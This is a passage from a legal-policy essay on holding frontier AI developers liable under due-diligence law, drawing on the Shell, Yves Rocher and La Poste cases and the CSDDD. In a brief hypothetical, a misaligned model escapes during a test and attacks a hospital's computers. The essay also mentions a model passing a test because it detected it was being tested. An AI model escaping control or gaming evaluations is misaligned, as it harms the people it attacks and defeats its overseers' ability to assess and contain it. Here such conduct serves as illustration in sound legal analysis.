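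The Hague court considered how severe the danger was, how much the company had contributed to it, and how much the company could help reduce it. A frontier developer would struggle to deny the severity of a pandemic or its own power over its models. It could more easily dispute its contribution. The judges could start from the established fact that fossil fuels are largely responsible for climate change, but there is no comparable fact about the cause of a catastrophe that has not happened.

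The Dutch courts also considered who may sue in this case. They would not accept a claim on behalf of the world's population, but accepted one on behalf of people in the Netherlands because climate change would affect them in broadly similar ways. An association could make the same argument about a pandemic without showing that its members faced an unusual danger.

The outcome is still uncertain. Milieudefensie wants Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, but the Court of Appeal refused to order any percentage. At the Supreme Court hearing on 22 May 2026, Milieudefensie (2026) argued that a specific figure had a solid legal basis, while Shell (2026) objected that its opponents were "effectively asking the courts to design climate policy". In *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026) expect the court's independent legal adviser to give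 an opinion by March 2027 and the court to rule between April and September.

Milieudefensie filed a second case against Shell in May 2026, asking the court to stop the company producing oil and gas from fields where it took the final investment decision after 1 January 2022. This case is a better precedent to follow for AI than the first, because a judge who is unwilling to set a maximum level of risk might still forbid a specific act, such as publishing a particular model's weights.

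Other courts may not follow the Dutch courts. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz and did not accept that civil courts have a role in setting such duties, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

### Would a risk left off the map prove causation?

After an AI disaster, a claimant in France would have to link the deaths to a fault in the developer's vigilance plan. Showing that the plan omitted a risk would probably not be enough. In the Yves Rocher case, the Paris court also relied on the parent company's knowledge of the danger and its power to intervene. How well that reasoning fits AI depends on who causes the harm.

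Suppose a misaligned model escapes during a test and attacks a hospital's computers. The developer had included only released models in its risk map, although it had warned in its own safety report that this model could be reckless. The case would be close to Yves Rocher, because the developer knew of the danger, controlled the test and could have checked the internet connection. The claimant could also identify the missing precaution, which the Paris court did not do in Yves Rocher.

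If a customer used a hosted model to plan an attack, the claimant would need more evidence, because the developer could argue that the attacker would have got around any filter or used another model. The claimant would want the attacker's conversations with the model, to show that it gave real help, and tests showing that an available safeguard would have blocked that help.

If the safeguard had a 60% chance of stopping the attack, a French court might award 60% of the damages as compensation for the lost chance. For a million deaths, that would still be €1.8 trillion, or 18 times what the developer in the example owns.

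Claims are hardest to prove when the model's weights can be downloaded. The developer has no record of the attacker's conversations with the model, so the claimant may be unable to show which model the attacker used.

A legislature could address this by reversing the burden of proof. If the claimant showed that the developer knew of a serious risk and omitted it from the map, the developer would have to prove that including it would not have prevented the harm. This would be fair in most cases, because the developer has the evidence. It would also be better for the legislature to adopt this rule openly than for judges to reach much the same result by inference.

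According to Kierans and colleagues, nuclear law keeps operators liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. Under the same rule, an AI developer that protected its model weights badly would be liable for harm an attacker caused by stealing and using them.

### Speed

An injunction or an order from a supervisor is useful only if it comes in time. The Shell case began in 2019 and will have lasted about eight years if the Supreme Court rules in 2027. The litigation against Cisco had been pending since 2011, according to *Complete Supreme Court victory for Cisco in landmark Alien Tort Statute case* (2026) by Davis Polk, which represented Cisco. A developer that released a model every four months would release twelve during a four-year case like Yves Rocher.

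A judge can reduce this problem by ordering the developer to follow a procedure rather than correct one document. For example, the order could require the developer to test whether each future model can help with biological weapons, and to have an outsider check the results before release. That order would still be useful after the model that prompted the lawsuit became obsolete.

A supervisor can act faster. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that, under the CSDDD as adopted in 2024, national authorities can demand information, investigate, and order a company to stop or correct a breach. They can also take interim measures when severe harm is imminent. For a downloadable model, it would be sensible to ask whether publication, rather than the harm itself, is imminent, because an order could no longer work after publication.

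Omnibus I changed how often a company has to monitor the effectiveness of its due diligence from every twelve months to every five years, according to ClientEarth's comparison. A developer that releases a model every four months could release fifteen models between two routine checks.

### Secrecy and technical competence

A claimant usually has to start with what the developer has published. The La Poste judgment lets a company keep its detailed risk map confidential, so the claimant may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one until a judge orders disclosure. The judge could restrict access to the parties' lawyers and independent experts, but the claimant first has to persuade the judge that there is a case worth investigating. A supervisor that can demand documents does not face this obstacle.

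Judges also have to understand what they receive, but they can see without engineering training that a developer left out a category of risk, never ran a test it had promised, or counted its safeguards twice. The Paris judges were not experts in parcel delivery, yet they found a similar fault in La Poste's ranking.

A court would find it harder to judge whether a filter is strong enough, or whether a model passed a test only because it detected that it was being tested. An AI case would lack the agreed science available in the TotalEnergies case, and many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers. The court would need its own experts, with access to the model.

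In aviation, specialists do most of this work. Kierans and colleagues describe standards for aircraft software that require companies to document their work throughout the software's life, so that authorities can audit it. An AI regulator with similar staff and records could examine far more than a judge who sees one case every few years. The national authorities under the CSDDD would probably need the AI Office's help to do this.

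### Who can start a case

Before a disaster, the people at risk usually do not know they are in danger. Associations can go to court on their behalf in France and the Netherlands, but cannot seek the penalties in California's SB 53. The CSDDD lets people outside a company submit "substantiated concerns" to a supervisor, one of the enforcement tools that Van den Berghe and colleagues analyse. Submitting a concern is cheaper than suing, but the supervisor decides how to respond.

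Relying on supervisors alone would be risky, because a government may want its leading developer to succeed or may use the developer's models itself. Giving associations a right to go to court is a useful check on a supervisor that does nothing. The developer's own staff are the most likely to know of a danger, so whistleblower protection may matter as much as the rules on who can sue.

### Would developers write less down?

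Both lawsuits and supervision depend on records, and companies may respond by keeping fewer of them. Law360's *UK Human Rights Plans Could Bolster Claims With Paper Trail* reports that lawyers expect the UK's planned due diligence law to create evidence of what companies knew and how they responded, which could lead to more litigation.

Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation makes AI safer and reduces the liability of responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce a company's exposure. They also cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The companies followed formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted.

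Both views can be right, because records help a company that acted well and hurt one that did not. But a developer doesn't know in advance which it will turn out to be. A memo that accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk looks responsible until an accident happens but may look reckless afterwards, so a cautious lawyer might advise against writing it.

A duty to document would give developers less reason to stay silent about risks. If the law required a particular test and the developer had no record of it, the court could assume that the test would have revealed the danger, so the developer would gain nothing by skipping it. This works for known dangers, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons, but legislators cannot list every test in advance. An engineer who noticed something unexpected could still decide not to mention it.

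A safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, would encourage that engineer to speak. For example, the law could exempt a developer from fines and punitive damages over a danger that it promptly recorded, reported to the supervisory authority and tried to correct. Victims could still claim ordinary compensation, and a court could still order better precautions.

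For catastrophic risk this would be a good exchange, because the threat of damages is weak anyway and early information about a dangerous model could be extremely valuable. The conditions would have to require the developer to act on the danger by a deadline that the supervisor could enforce. Otherwise a developer could report a danger, release the model the next day and keep its protection.
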